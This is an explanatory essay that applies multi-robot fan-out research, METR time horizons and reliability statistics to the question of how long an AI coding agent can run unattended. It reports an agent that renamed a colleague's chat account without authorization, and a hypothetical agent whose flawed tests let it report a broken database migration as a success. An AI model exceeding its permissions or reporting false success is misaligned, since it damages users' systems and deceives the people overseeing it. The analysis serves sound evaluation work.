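Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. A car, for example, is active for the whole journey but has almost no neglect time, because the driver steers throughout. Fan-out is then activity time divided by interaction time. Activity time is easy to record, but it doesn't show whether the user gave a new command because the robot needed help or out of impatience. Records of software agents have the same weakness.

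Olsen and Wood measured fan-out directly by giving each person more robots than anyone could use and counting how many were active on average. Their first volunteers were paid but didn't try very hard, which kept fan-out low. So they had eight people at a time race on identical computers for cash prizes. Each person had 18 robots and had to find 10 targets in a maze that stayed hidden until a robot explored it.

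The simple robots drove straight at their goal and stopped at any obstacle. The bouncing robots bounced off obstacles but could get trapped in dead ends. The planning robots detected everything within a certain radius and planned a path through that area. All three had the same controls, so if the formula was right, activity time divided by fan-out should be about the same for each. Olsen and Wood called this ratio interaction effort, because they couldn't directly observe how long people spent thinking about a robot.

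| Robot | Obstacle density | Activity time | Fan-out | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| Bouncing | 35% | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 4.99 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 22% | 11.36 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 24.18 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

Interaction effort did stay about the same, with no statistically significant difference between the robots at either density. Having fewer obstacles helped the planning robots most, raising their activity time by 68%, compared with 14% for the simple robots. Removing some of a task's difficulties therefore helps some machines more than others.

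The formula fitted less well in other races. On a smaller screen, where people had to scroll around the maze, interaction effort rose by 25 to 46%, with the largest increase for the simple robots. People could barely keep one simple robot going, and they spent their time entering commands instead of planning. In separate races, making the bouncing robots five times as fast cut their fan-out from 4.44 to 1.62, but each robot also took less effort to manage, probably because people had fewer others to keep track of.

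Interaction time partly depends on how many machines a person is running. Olsen and Goodrich suggested that the largest limit on fan-out, regardless of the robots' abilities, is the effort it takes a person to work out a robot's situation after attending to something else. Hall had the same difficulty with coding agents.

Olsen and Wood used simulated robots that could not crash or break down. They acknowledge that people would trust real robots less and so interrupt them sooner.

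### The robot's ability and the supervisor's estimate

The number of robots also changes neglect time. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), 12 people used teams of two, four, six or eight identical robots to collect objects from a maze. Measured neglect times were much longer in the larger teams, while interaction times barely changed. People with two robots tended to micromanage them, often changing a robot's route before it had finished. People with eight were too busy to do that, and they also sent robots deeper into the maze, so each trip took longer.

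The teams did best with four to six robots. The prediction from Olsen and Goodrich's formula rose almost in proportion to the size of the team used for the measurements, and it was in the right range only when the measurements came from teams of six and eight. Adding waiting times made the predictions more consistent but too low, and neither of the other two methods that Crandall and Cummings tried was reliable.

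A measured neglect time therefore mixes how long the robot could have continued with how long somebody chose to leave it. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can operate self-sufficiently from the time a human estimates that it can. Goodrich, who helped develop the original measure, co-wrote this correction.

The robot's self-sufficient time sets an upper limit on fan-out, and people fall further below that limit the more they underestimate or overestimate what the robot can do. Take the robot that manages 18 minutes alone. A supervisor who trusts it for only 8 minutes returns every 10 minutes, counting the 2 minutes of attention, and can handle five robots instead of ten. If a supervisor with ten of these robots leaves each one for 38 minutes, each is idle for the last 20, so on average only five are working. In their own study, Perkins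 and colleagues found that the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could run, while the new model was more accurate.

To test such a model, researchers have to record both times. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes escape-room simulations that do this, in which one player directs a team of robots to find keys and open locks. In the first version, whenever the player gives a robot instructions, they estimate how long it will work alone. They can't watch the robot continuously after that, and a countdown based on the estimate shows when to return. The software calculates the true time from the robot's speed and the distance it has to travel.

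A later version deals with the problem that Olsen and Wood could not solve. If the player interrupts a robot early, the software adds the time the robot would have needed to finish its planned path, so an impatient player no longer makes the robot look less capable. This relies on knowing the path in advance, so it is less exact when traffic forces the robot to change route. The software also counts any activity as acceptable performance. That is reasonable for a robot carrying a key, but it would also count a coding agent as performing acceptably while the agent built on a wrong guess.

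*Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) tested the new model in a less predictable setting and again found it more accurate than the two older ones. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) concluded from three experiments that the number of machines a person can run depends on how well the person's attention matches the machines' abilities, and that greater autonomy alone isn't enough.

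METR's 12-hour figure may persuade a developer to leave the agent alone for longer. This changes the developer's estimate of how long the agent can work without help, but not how long it actually can. If the developer had already been checking the agent at about the right intervals, longer intervals will match its actual ability less well.

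## Why human task time does not convert directly into unattended running time

On its results page, METR says the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI spends on it. A 12-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that a developer can leave an agent alone for 12 hours. Thomas Kwa, who co-led the original study, made the same point in a January 2026 note for METR, describing the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Labour is serial when each step depends on the one before, so adding people doesn't shorten it. In its November 2026 tests, METR still scored each task's difficulty by how long human testers took to finish it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

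### Agents usually finish sooner than people

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR says this is because they take fewer actions and many of them write code much faster than a person can. They take fewer actions because they need to look up less and can often write in one go code that a programmer would write, test and revise. David Rein told AXRP in September 2025 that agents took roughly 10 to 50 actions on METR's longer tasks, with a lot of reasoning before each one.

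If an agent works r times as fast as a person, then

running time = human task time / r

A task that takes a human 12 hours takes an agent four hours if it works three times as fast, and 72 minutes if it works ten times as fast. An agent that starts at 8 p.m. would finish by midnight at the slower speed and by 9:12 p.m. at the faster one, then sit idle until the developer got up.

The developer can't know r in advance. METR's "several times faster" covers only successful runs, and a failed run may end after a few minutes because the agent gives up, or continue until it has used up its budget. Speed also depends on things other than ability. Anthropic's fast mode for Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as quickly without making the model any better at hard tasks. How much running time this saves depends on the job. In the 14.6-hour phone-app session, it would have saved about 136 of the 227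 minutes the model spent thinking and writing, and the session would still have lasted more than 12 hours.

Longer units such as months can also cause confusion, because Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours. An agent running around the clock reaches 167 hours in just under a week. If it works five times as fast as a person, it finishes a one-month task in about 33 hours.

The difference in units also complicates a comparison that Anthropic made in February 2026. METR had estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while only one in a thousand of Claude Code's turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warned that the two figures are not directly comparable, because one measures difficulty and the other elapsed time, and because METR's tests involve no human interaction. It still took the two together as a sign that people give agents less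 freedom than the agents could handle. That may be true, but the figures are weak evidence for it, because an agent working at seven times human speed would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes, which would eliminate the apparent gap.

### When an absence stops being useful

Leaving an agent alone stops being useful when the agent finishes, when it stops to wait for a person, or when its work falls below the acceptable level, whichever comes first. If F, Q and B are the running times at which these happen, then

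useful unattended time = min(F, Q, B)

An event that never happens counts as infinitely late. For the early robots, waiting and working badly were much the same, since a stopped robot made no progress towards its goal. The distinction matters for a software agent because the agent can message the user when it has a question, but when it is building on a mistake it still appears to be working.

Suppose the developer tries three jobs on three nights with an agent that works five times as fast as a person. The figures are invented.

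| Job | Human task time | Finishes (F) | Stops to ask (Q) | Goes wrong (B) | Useful unattended time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an invoice importer | 10 hours | 2 hours | never | never | 2 hours |
| Add the outside login | 4 hours | 48 minutes | 15 minutes | never | 15 minutes |
| Move the database | 12 hours | 2 hours 24 minutes | never | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |

The invoice importer job goes well, and the agent runs out of work after two hours. The login job is the earlier one in which the agent asked about existing passwords. Its F is the time when the agent would have finished if somebody had answered immediately.

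Forty minutes into the database move, the agent wrongly assumes that the old system stored times in the local time zone instead of Greenwich time. Every order it copies after that has the wrong hour. The agent's tests rely on the same assumption, so they pass, and the agent reports success after 2 hours 24 minutes. This job has the longest human task time of the three, but the developer could usefully have stayed away for only a third as long as with the invoice importer.

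A time horizon, together with the slope of the fitted curve, gives the chance that an agent's work on a task of a given length will pass, meaning that the agent finishes without a mistake it fails to repair. It doesn't show when a mistake happens, because METR scores only the result. It also doesn't show how long the agent will take to finish, which depends on the job and the agent's speed. An agent with a longer horizon doesn't take longer over the same job, and may well take less time.

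The horizon contains almost no information about when an agent will stop to ask a question. METR's tasks come with full instructions, and nobody is there to answer questions. In a note for METR, Kwa considers an AI with a three-year horizon. This could mean that the AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with no feedback at all. Kwa says there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks with repeated exchanges with a person.

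Records of agents in use have a different gap. In Anthropic's data, a turn ends when Claude Code finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, so a mistake is recorded only if the user notices it and steps in. The database move would appear as an uninterrupted turn of 2 hours 24 minutes and would look like the most successful of the three nights.

### Tasks that break the link

An agent can run for far longer than its time horizon on some jobs. Suppose the developer has a thousand unrelated problems that each take a person one hour. An agent that did them one after another at five times human speed would run for 200 hours, or more than eight days. METR would count this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, for the same reason that it wouldn't treat the 180 database queries, or a search for a few facts in ten million words of text, as one long task.

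GPT-5, with its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, could do this. The curve fitted to its results puts its chance of success on a one-hour task at about 66%. If each problem starts in a fresh session, a mistake in one can't affect the next, so GPT-5 should do as well on the last day as on the first. The developer can stay away for all eight days if they can accept about a third of the answers being wrong.

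Watching a machine work can also take a long time without being difficult. Training a neural network might take three days, during which an engineer spends ten minutes starting it and then looks at a graph for five minutes, three times a day. That is 55 minutes of labour spread over 72 hours, and an agent can't shorten the training by working faster. Counting the waiting as human task time would make this a 72-hour task, more than twice as long as anything in METR's January suite, although a junior engineer could do it. A short script that checks for errors every ten minutes could also run unattended for the three days.

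How long the agent can run unattended here depends on how soon something breaks and whether the agent deals with it. If the training crashes after nine hours and the agent doesn't notice, the computers stand idle for the remaining 63. The 55 minutes of labour don't reflect that lost time.

Researchers can separate labour from elapsed time by limiting only the labour. In the pilot study behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people worked with an AI model to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing model. Each participant had eight hours of active working time. Limiting active time suits work in which people often wait for a program to run.

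Other jobs are far shorter than the horizon and still need somebody present. Suppose the last step of the database move is to delete the old database, which takes a person two minutes. That is 1/360 of Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, and the fitted curve gives the model about a 97% chance of success on tasks of this length. But if the new copy is incomplete, deleting the old one loses the customers' records for good. In a note for METR, Kwa warns that a horizon of X hours doesn't mean people can delegate every task shorter than X, because some tasks need very high reliability and are hard to check.

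Irreversible actions also break neglect time's assumption that a returning supervisor can bring performance back up. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't undo what it has already done to outside systems. The restored agent may even repeat an action it has already completed, such as a payment.

Irreversible actions are rare. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If every action were equally likely to be irreversible, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. Irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so many long runs will contain none and some will contain several. Before an overnight run, the developer can often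 tell whether a job is likely to include them by reading through it, and can withhold permission for a step such as a deletion until morning.

### How repeated failures lengthen a run

A long run may simply mean that the agent kept failing. Wang and colleagues distinguish between the length a task requires and the length a run reaches. In their example, a task that needs twenty operations takes eighty because of repeated failures.

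A simple model shows how this could happen. If each attempt at an operation succeeds with probability p, and the agent retries until it succeeds, it needs 1/p attempts per operation on average. Then

expected attempts = operations required / p

If an agent must complete 20 operations and each attempt has a 1/4 chance of success, it makes 80 attempts on average, retrying each operation until it succeeds. A better agent with a 4/5 chance makes 25 on average, so if each attempt takes the same time, it finishes in less than a third of the time. Comparing the agents only by how long they worked would therefore make the worse one look more capable.

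Wang and colleagues also describe a run in which the agent made no progress for most of the time. The agent worked in a simulated software company and had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, and for the last 81 turns the agent reported that it was still waiting. It never copied the code or changed the account's name back.

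This agent worked for 22 minutes without help, but its useful unattended time ended when it renamed the account without authorization. Early mistakes of this kind seem to be common. In half of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the fault occurred within the first 18% of the run. The agent was also waiting for a person who did not know they had been asked anything, so a supervisor relying on a notification would not have received one.

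An agent can run for a long time just because it is slow, even if it isn't failing. One comment on *tdko's Shortform* mocked the idea that working continuously for 30 hours shows autonomy, since anyone could get the same result from a much older model by limiting how much text it produces per hour. Anthropic had advertised runs of about that length for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose time horizon was 113 minutes. The two figures are compatible. Sonnet 4.5 may have done 30 hours of useful work, for example on a job made up of many smaller tasks, but the length of the run alone doesn't show that it did.

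Counting something other than hours doesn't solve the problem, because different measures of the same run can give very different results. The measures Wang and colleagues list include actions, text processed, changes to outside systems and the number of sessions. In a test where agents manage a simulated vending business, runs exceed 20 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), although each decision is simple. The agent in the chat took 98 actions, but the damage came from its only two changes to outside systems, the new account name and the misdirected message.

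### The case for a weaker link

Even if hours of human work don't convert into hours of running time, people might still be able to leave an agent with a longer time horizon alone for longer. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and to improvements in adapting to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. These should also help an agent that nobody is watching. If a test fails overnight, an agent that tries a different fix gets further than one that repeats the first fix until morning. Similarly, the maze robots that could plan around obstacles stayed active at least three times as long per command as those that stopped at them.

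In its pilot study, METR randomly assigned participants to Opus 4.6 or to Fable 5, a later Anthropic model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. But the participants worked with the models throughout, so the study can't show how long either model would have lasted alone.

However, in the failed runs that Kwa and colleagues read, o1 gave up too early twice as often as the older GPT-4, though this may be because its failures came from harder tasks. The researchers also noticed that agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information. A person nearby would be most useful in those situations, and a long time horizon measured on tasks with clear goals may not mean that an agent can handle them well.

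People also tend to give better agents harder work. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If a developer gives a new model more ambitious jobs, the time until the first question might not grow at all. Claude Code's longest turns grew steadily longer between October 2025 and January 2026, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that ability was not the only cause, and suggests that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed.

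Longer absences don't necessarily save attention either. Kwa argues in a note for METR that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, each of which takes a person longer to sort out. For example, if the robot that works for 18 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention instead worked for 36 and needed 4, its fan-out would still be 10. This change wouldn't let a supervisor handle more agents, but it would give a developer who wants to sleep 18 more minutes before the agent needed attention.

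Time horizons are good enough to rank models by how long they can run unattended when the horizons are far apart and the models do the same job with the same scaffold and instructions. Opus 4.6's horizon is more than six times Sonnet 4.5's, which is a good reason to prefer it for the database move. Smaller gaps are much weaker evidence. Kwa sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, and Cotra wrote in March 2026 that it had become really hard to tell models apart at the top of METR's range. The ranking may also not hold for other kinds of work. Kwa reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where the agent must operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. A model that leads on code could get stuck first on a job that requires clicking through a phone app.

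The ranking doesn't give the developer a number of hours. If one model's horizon is six times another's, the developer can't necessarily leave it alone six times as long, because when it finishes, first asks a question or first makes a serious mistake depends on the job as well as the model. To estimate hours, the developer would have to record when each of these happened in their own runs. The first serious mistake would be the hardest to time, because somebody would have to read back through the night's work to find it. Kwa says that converting horizons into research speed-up would likewise need much richer data, such as editor logs or screen recordings showing how long people spend prompting, waiting and checking.

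## Success thresholds: 50%, 80% and higher

A developer may accept a 50% chance of success on a 12-hour overnight job because the agent can try again the next night if it fails. But an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, so retries help less than they would if each run were independent. With independent runs, the chance of at least one success would be 75% after two nights and 98% after six.

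### What even odds mean for one task

A two-hour horizon could mean that a model can do half of all two-hour tasks, or that it has a 50% chance of completing each one. METR says it is somewhere in between. For example, on tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If GPT-5 attempts 12 such tasks, four of each kind, and passes the mixed ones half the time, then on average it fails six on the first night, the four it never passes and two of the mixed ones. Rerunning those six produces one more pass on average. A rerun therefore has a one in six chance of working after one failure and a one in ten chance after two.

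| Runs allowed | Chance of at least one pass if runs were independent | Chance with GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 63% |
| 6 | 98% | 66% |

In this simplified version, no number of reruns can raise the chance above two thirds. The real limit is probably a little higher, because GPT-5 may occasionally pass some of the tasks it seems unable to do. METR gives an agent only six to eight runs at a task, and an agent that passes a task one time in ten would still fail six runs in a row more than half the time.

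Reruns also help only if the developer can tell that a run failed. A developer who can't might instead run the agent twice and compare the results. In the example, both runs pass on five of the 12 tasks and both fail on another five. If failed runs tend to go wrong in the same way, matching results are no evidence that the work is right. An agent that wrongly assumes a database stores local times may well assume it again in the second run.

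The newer Opus 4.6 has a more mixed record. Cotra reports that METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and ten some of the time, and never solved the other five. If it passes the mixed ones half the time, a rerun after one failure has a one in four chance of succeeding. That is better than GPT-5's one in six, though 19 tasks are too few to say how much better.

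Nguyen and Fithian build this pattern into their statistical model by letting each pairing of an agent and a task have its own success rate. Further runs of the same pairing then add less information, because they mostly repeat what the earlier runs showed. For the same reason, a developer whose job failed would do better to change the instructions or fill in missing context for the second night than to repeat an identical run. Switching to another model may help less than the developer hopes, since models tend to pass and fail the same tasks.

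### The gap between 50% and 80%

Most people would want a better than 50% chance of success before leaving an agent to run overnight, and METR also publishes 80% horizons. The figures below come from METR's original task suite of March 2025, which it calls Time Horizon 1.0, and the enlarged suite of January 2026, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1.

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
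|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.0 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.0 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |

The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo, who shared them when GPT-5 came out. METR gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, after a correction that raised it by 9% from about 1 hour 10 minutes. All four models predate the tests that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026.

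A developer who needs an 80% success rate can therefore give Opus 4.6 tasks of a little over an hour. The 12-hour database move is ten times too long. The limit may be even lower in practice. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart.

The two horizons can also grow at different rates. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon gained two minutes. Someone choosing a model for jobs that need 80% reliability would have seen almost no reason to switch. METR attributed the wide gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons to a flatter success curve, because the model did comparatively well on longer tasks. Over a longer period, according to METR, the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. The 80% horizon's apparent catch-up in the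 table, from 27 to 70 minutes, may be partly due to a change in the task suite between those two measurements.

### How the fitted curve moves the 80% horizon

The 80% horizon depends heavily on how METR fits the curve, and a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten it. The penalty for each outcome is based on the logarithm of its predicted probability, so failing a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success counts ten times as much as failing one with even odds. A flatter curve reduces the penalty for failures on very easy tasks, but it also predicts more failures on moderately short tasks, which shortens the 80% horizon.

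When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's runs on tasks under 15 minutes as passes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The statistical error that METR corrected in March 2026 had also flattened the curves. Before the correction, METR had given Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. The correction shortened the 50% horizon and lengthened the 80% one, although the model's results were the same.

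METR then tried 11 other ways of fitting the curve. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even a trivial task has a small chance of failure. Another averages the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length, without assuming a shape for the curve. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives cut 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

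In METR's comparison of alternatives, a single slope for all models gave the smallest prediction errors on both measures. METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted the curves to the rest and checked how well they predicted the missing results. Nguyen and Fithian also found that the single slope beat METR's usual method on 11 of their 12 measures. Their own more flexible curves did better still, including on a score that tests the 80% horizon directly.

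When all models are fitted with a single slope, the percentages in METR's note give Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 36 minutes. The ratio between them is 5.2, close to GPT-5's 5.5, and this fit makes it the same for every model. Much of the ratio's apparent rise from about five to more than ten could therefore come from estimating each model's slope separately on too few tasks. The models' true slopes could still differ, even though the single-slope fit predicts better, because the separate estimates may be too noisy to capture real differences.

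If the models share a slope, the 80% horizon is just the 50% horizon divided by 5.2. Even with separate slopes, the two horizons are not fully independent estimates, because the same two parameters determine both, as Thomas Kwa explains in his January 2026 note for METR. Kwa says the 80% horizon was "kind of an afterthought" that served as a check on the main result. He would prefer a more flexible curve, but METR has too few tasks to fit many more parameters.

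Errors in the human task times also pull the 80% horizon down. If METR rates a task at ten minutes and it takes three hours, an agent's failures on it will look like failures on easy work. METR suggests that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer for this reason, though it can't rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase. But most recent models have shorter 80% horizons when METR leaves out the public tasks. For Opus 4.6, the uncorrected figure drops to about 51 minutes.

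The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is between about 50 minutes and two and a half hours, depending on these choices. That range is too wide for deciding whether to give it a 90-minute job, but it does rule out an 80% chance of success on a typical 12-hour job.

### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon

For GPT-5, the 50% horizon h is 137 minutes and the slope β is about 0.815. Putting p = 0.99 into the formula for other success rates, h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), gives a horizon of

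137 × (1/99)^(1/0.815) ≈ 137 × 0.00356 ≈ 0.49 minutes

or about 29 seconds. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table:

| Success rate | GPT-5 (suite 1.0) | Opus 4.6 (suite 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 11 h 59 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 1 h 10 min |
| 90% | 9 min | 18 min |
| 95% | 4 min | 5 min |
| 98% | 69 seconds | 62 seconds |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 19 seconds |

At success thresholds of 98% and above, Opus 4.6 has a shorter time horizon than GPT-5. It is more likely that the curves are wrong at that end than that a newer and much more capable model became less dependable on tasks of under a minute. The 19-second and 29-second estimates are therefore not a sound basis for planning.

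Small errors in the success rate change the horizon far more at high thresholds. If GPT-5's true success rate at some task length is one percentage point below the target, the horizon changes by about 5% for a 50% target and about 8% for an 80% target. For a 99% target, it changes by a factor of 2.4, the difference between 29 seconds and 69 seconds.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says measuring them would take many more tasks, and these would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people reliably. In the January note for METR, Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. A number of that size is plausible because an agent that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 different tasks in a row about 5% of the time. Even a perfect score on 300 tasks would therefore only just show that the failure rate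 is below 1%.

Kwa doesn't say how wide each range should be. In Nguyen and Fithian's charts, the longest task in each range is four times the length of the shortest. At that width, METR would need nine ranges to cover one second to 30 hours, and so 2,700 tasks, but the January suite has 228. Running each task more often would not make up the difference, because repeated passes on one task reveal nothing about the tasks the agent would fail. Kwa wants the tasks to be diverse for the same reason, since the suite could otherwise miss the kind of task the agent fails in use.

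Measuring a 99% horizon would also require tasks that are almost free of faults. Kwa says that far fewer than 1% of them could have wrong or unfair scoring. If 2% of tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the instructions or the scoring, a perfect agent would score 98% at every length, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat.

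METR's March note mentions research suggesting that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks, which is a success rate of 99% to 99.5%. An agent that matched them would be close to the limit of what such a suite could detect, and the people who write and score the tasks make mistakes too.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%. If so, they are also growing quickly, but a developer would need to know their current length, not just their growth rate, to work out which jobs an agent can do 99 times out of 100.

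### How much reliability a job needs

The developer can work out the success rate a job needs from how much harm a failure would do and how likely they are to notice it. Let V be the value of a success compared with getting the job done some other way, L the loss from an unnoticed failure, K the cost of running the agent and checking the result, and m the share of failures that the check misses. V, L and K are in hours of the developer's time. If the developer notices a failure, they throw the work away and lose only K.

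With success rate p, the average gain from a run is

pV − K − (1 − p)mL

This is above zero when

p > (K + mL) / (V + mL)

If the developer doesn't check at all and the run costs almost nothing, K is 0 and m is 1, so the condition becomes p > L/(V + L). The 50% horizon is then a suitable guide to unchecked work only if the loss from an unnoticed failure is less than the value of a success. At an 80% success rate, the loss can be up to four times that value.

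Take the invoice importer, which would take a skilled newcomer ten hours. Suppose that a success saves the developer ten hours and that a hidden fault would cost 20 hours to put right. If the developer uses the program unchecked, the agent needs a success rate above 20/30, or 67%. But the developer can feed it last year's invoices and compare the totals with the accounts. If this takes half an hour and misses 2% of failures, the required rate is

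(0.5 + 0.02 × 20) / (10 + 0.02 × 20) ≈ 9%

On METR's curve, Opus 4.6 has about a 53% chance of completing a typical ten-hour task. That is too low for the developer to use the program unchecked, but well above what they need if checking it takes half an hour. When work is this quick to test, even the 50% horizon is a cautious limit.

The database move is different because its errors can stay hidden, as the time-zone mistake did when the agent's own tests passed. Suppose a correct move saves 12 hours. If nobody notices the error for months, the wrong times spread into deliveries, refunds and tax records, and repairing them takes 600 hours. Without a check, the agent needs a success rate above 600/612, or about 98%, to save time on average.

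Kwa gives the same figure in the January note for METR, saying that tasks that are both critical and hard to verify need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. Neither condition is enough alone, because the 600-hour loss would matter much less if the developer could reliably spot the error in the morning, and a hidden error would matter little if it were easy to fix. Under the formula, an unchecked task needs a 98% success rate when an unnoticed failure does 49 times as much harm as a success does good.

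A mediocre check barely helps. If the developer spends three hours reading through the agent's code and catches half of all failures, the required success rate falls only from 98% to 97%, because the remaining failures still cost 600 hours each. If three hours of checking caught 99% of failures, the required rate would be

(3 + 0.01 × 600) / (12 + 0.01 × 600) = 50%

To get that close, the check must not rely on the agent's assumptions. For example, the developer could compare the time of every order with the payment company's records, which would expose a wrong time zone immediately. Opus 4.6 has roughly a 50% chance of success on a typical 12-hour task, so with such a check the job would about break even. Without one, the developer would need a far more reliable agent. On the curve, the 98% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about a minute. That number is unreliable, but the true horizon would have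 to be about 700 times longer to cover the database move.

METR's success rates are averages over many tasks, and a developer may know that the agent handles a particular job well. But showing 98% reliability from experience takes a long record. An agent with a true success rate of 98% would get through 150 runs without a failure about 5% of the time, so the developer would need roughly 150 carefully checked successes in a row to be fairly confident that the rate is higher. A job that runs every night would take five months to produce that record. The database move happens only once, though the developer could rehearse it on copies of the data.

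## How performance falls over a long run

A success rate for a whole job doesn't show when the agent is likely to fail. The simplest assumption is that the risk stays constant, so an agent that hasn't failed yet is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in its first. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, the hazard rate. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in 2025 that AI agents have a roughly constant hazard rate.

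### Ord's half-life model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) treats a task as a chain of small steps and assumes that the agent must get every one of them right. If each step succeeds with probability q, a task of n steps succeeds with probability q^n. Let T be the agent's 50% time horizon. A task of length 2T is two stretches of length T in a row, so the agent completes it with probability 1/2 × 1/2. For any human task time t,

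success = (1/2)^(t/T) = 2^(−t/T)

Radioactive atoms decay by the same formula, with T as their half-life. An agent's half-life is measured by how long the work would take a human. The formula explains why an agent that can do one day's work may fail at two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

To find the horizon for another success rate p, set the formula equal to p and solve for t:

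t = T × log₂(1/p)

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, since log₂(1/0.8) is 0.322. The 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, since log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten, so the 99.9% horizon is 1/693 of the 50% horizon.

METR's time horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord considered that ratio, 0.25, close enough to the formula's 0.322 given the noise in the data. The formula fits GPT-5 less well. From GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's figure is 25. The formula also underestimates success on long tasks, giving GPT-5 a 9% chance of completing an eight-hour task, compared with 26% on METR's curve.

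### Hamilton's changing hazard

Both errors would make sense if the hazard was high at first and then fell. Hamilton (2026) tested this with the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it adds one number, the shape κ, to Ord's formula:

success = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard rises with time if κ is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls if κ is below 1, as it does for newborn animals, which are most at risk in their first days.

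Under this formula, the 80% horizon is T × 0.322^(1/κ). GPT-5's 80% horizon is 25 minutes and its 50% horizon is 137 minutes, a ratio of 0.182, so κ = log 0.322 / log 0.182, or about 0.67. At that value, the hazard drops by about a fifth each time the task time doubles. The table compares the three curves for GPT-5, all of which give a 50% success rate at 137 minutes.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.67 | METR's logistic curve |
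|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 44 min | 25 min | 25 min |
| 99% horizon | 2 min | 14 s | 29 s |
| Success on an eight-hour task | 9% | 20% | 26% |

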